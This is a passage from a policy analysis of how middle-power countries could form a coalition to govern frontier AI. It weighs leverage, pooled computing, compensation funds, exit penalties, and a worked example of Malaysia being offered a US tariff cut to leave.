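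That argument is a good one against a small country acting alone, as the earlier example of a developer choosing to leave showed. It is weaker against a group of countries that copies tests the developer already does for Europe. Deployment rules also can't prevent dangers that arise before deployment, such as those from the test that led to the breach of Hugging Face.

Winter-Levy and colleagues think the right strategy depends on the speed of AI progress and the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. They combine these into four possible worlds. In "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States restricts its best models, and other countries need to supply something it can't do without. The researchers think such a position in the supply chain would be valuable in almost every future, and most valuable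 where AI threatens middle powers most. They advise governments to keep their options open while they learn which world they are in.

This advice makes sense for the Netherlands, which controls a chokepoint. Malaysia has a weaker one, and Kenya has none. A country can also use its leverage only once in any negotiation, so if it trades a chokepoint for guaranteed access, it can't also use it to demand safety tests. If Washington is going to restrict its best models anyway, the threat of losing them is a weaker reason to stay out of a coalition.

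A Brookings paper proposes that middle powers pool computing power, training runs and testing, with a focus on robots and industrial systems. Under this approach, which it calls "modular sovereignty", members would control the most important layers of the technology and manage their dependence on others for the rest. Europe, Japan and South Korea would provide most of the capacity, and governments would support the effort by buying from one another's companies. The paper predicts that Washington would react even to this, perhaps with chip licences or tariffs on semiconductors, and it advises members to stockpile chips and write software that can move between suppliers. It explicitly opposes using members' place in the supply chain to exert pressure.

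ECFR goes further and hopes that a club of middle powers could reach the frontier more cheaply through joint research into new methods. The case for pooling resources is strong, given that the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 and all other countries together released 13. But Brookings estimates that its own, more modest plan would cost several hundred billion dollars, and five American companies may spend more than $700 billion this year.

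Supporters of restraint point out that access to the latest models doesn't protect a country from a catastrophe. An engineered disease would reach Jakarta whether or not Indonesian companies had that access. Many of these countries also have more to lose than richer ones because their health systems are weaker. On this view, governments that have a little influence over frontier developers should use it to make the models safer, because nobody else will do so for them. Critics can reply that exposure to a danger doesn't give a country any power over it.

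Much of this disagreement is about how far a coalition's rule would change what developers do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost Malaysia one year's GDP, about $430 billion. If Malaysia's membership cut the chance of that catastrophe over ten years by one percentage point, it would be worth $4.3 billion to the country. If it cut the chance by a hundredth of a point, it would be worth $43 million, less than Malaysia would lose from one delayed data centre. Restraint makes sense if the true value is near $4.3 billion, and Leicht's position makes sense if it is near $43 million, but nobody has measured which is closer.

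Some measures, including shared computing power and incident reports, are worth adopting on either view. Even a government that cares only about deployment can use incident reports to learn which models are failing. A ban on large training runs, by contrast, would give up access and provoke the frontier powers, and it makes sense only if the coalition has enough leverage to enforce it.

### Remedies against defection

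#### Money and a joint response

A compensation fund could repay a member for losses it suffers by enforcing the rule. Lithuania needed something like this in late 2021, when China blocked its exports after Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius under its own name. The EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization, which it later dropped, and in 2022 approved a Lithuanian scheme of up to €130 million in loans for affected companies. A compensation fund needs an agreed way to measure losses, because members could otherwise blame foreign pressure for an ordinary fall in exports. It should pay only for losses caused by a specific measure, such as a new tariff, and stop when that measure ends.

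The threat of joint retaliation might deter outside pressure. After Lithuania's experience, the EU adopted an Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023, which lets it respond to economic threats with tariffs or limits on services and public contracts. In January 2026 Trump threatened Britain and several EU states with tariffs for opposing his plans to acquire Greenland, and some European politicians called for using the instrument. The Council on Foreign Relations records that Trump dropped the threat against Britain five days after making it. Other things had changed by then, including talks within NATO, so the instrument may have contributed little to his decision.

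The drafting countries have no common trade policy, so they would find it hard to copy this. India is unlikely to risk its own trade talks over a tariff on Malaysian gloves. But the countries could keep a smaller promise. If a frontier power penalised one member for enforcing the treaty, no other member would license the disputed model until that member's case was settled. India would lose little by doing this, and a developer would no longer gain by having its government put pressure on the weakest member.

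New trade partners can also soften the pressure. Canada's agreement with Indonesia took effect on 1 December, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Sidhu announces entry into force of Canada-Indonesia Comprehensive Economic Partnership Agreement* (2026), and ASEAN's upgraded agreement with China took effect the same day. But some trade agreements with the United States limit this remedy. The United States could end its agreement with Malaysia or Indonesia if that country signed a preferential trade deal that jeopardised essential American interests, and its agreement with Guatemala if Guatemala signed one with a non-market economy. The American agreements with El Salvador and Argentina have no such clause, according to Supply Chain Dive.

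#### Timing, penalties and benefits

The 20 percent threshold protects the first countries to ratify but also creates a waiting period in which an outside power can see whose ratification is missing. Members could shorten this period by finishing their domestic procedures separately and depositing their ratifications together, as the United States and China did with the Paris climate agreement in September 2016. The drafting countries would still have to wait for the EU.

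Exit penalties work best when they are modest and automatic. The treaty could require two years' notice and a deposit that a member forfeits if it leaves. Because a government can quietly stop enforcing the rule without leaving, it should also risk losing its deposit if other members find, by a two-thirds vote, that it has done so. A huge deposit would shut out the poorest countries.

The coalition can reserve shared computing power and full test results for members, but it should share emergency warnings with everyone. If the institute learned that a model was helping someone to spread a disease, withholding the warning from a country that had left would endanger the members too.

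### A tariff cut for leaving

Suppose it is 2029, the treaty is in force, and the United States offers to remove its 10 percent tariff on Malaysian goods if Malaysia leaves. Malaysia exported about RM233 billion (roughly $54 billion) to the United States in 2025, according to Malay Mail. If the tariff applies to half of those exports, and the rest are exempt or fall under other duties, it costs $2.7 billion a year. American importers bear part of that cost, so assume removing the tariff is worth half as much to Malaysia, or $1.35 billion a year.

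That is a generous offer by current standards. The tariffs on Malaysia and Thailand differ by only 2.5 percentage points, which is worth about $340 million a year on the same assumptions.

Malaysia also has to consider how long the tariff cut would last. The United States announced a 24 percent tariff on Malaysian goods in April 2025, lowered it to 19 percent that August, and has since replaced it twice. Even the signed agreement lets the United States add new tariffs for security and similar reasons.

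Now suppose Malaysia would lose a deposit of 0.1 percent of GDP ($430 million) if it left, along with shared computing and training worth $50 million a year. The table shows its net gain from leaving over five years. In the last column, Malaysia must give two years' notice, and Washington cuts the tariff only when the withdrawal takes effect.

| Chance each year that Washington withdraws the offer or the cut | Malaysia can leave at once | Malaysia must give two years' notice |
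|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 40% | $2.4 billion | $0.4 billion |

In all four cases Malaysia still gains by leaving, so the penalties alone aren't enough to keep it in. But if Malaysia thinks Washington is unreliable, the notice period shrinks that gain enough that a compensation fund could offset the rest for about $75 million a year. If the other members split this cost in proportion to GDP, the EU would pay about $55 million and India about $10 million. Without the notice period, the fund would need almost $490 million a year.

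Keeping a member in is much harder if it trusts Washington. If Malaysia saw only a 10 percent chance each year that Washington would reverse course, and could leave the coalition at once, the fund would need to pay it nearly $1 billion a year, and Indonesia would soon report a similar offer. The members would probably do better to let Malaysia drop its most expensive duty, such as controls on large training runs, and keep it in the incident-reporting system.

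A threat would be harder to answer than an offer. If Washington raised the tariff from 10 to 24 percent, Malaysia would immediately start losing about $1.9 billion a year, on the same assumptions, and the notice period would only prolong the loss. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, the president has needed another legal basis for such a tariff, and a Section 301 case usually takes months. The members could use that time to agree on compensation and find other buyers, provided they had set up the fund before the threat.
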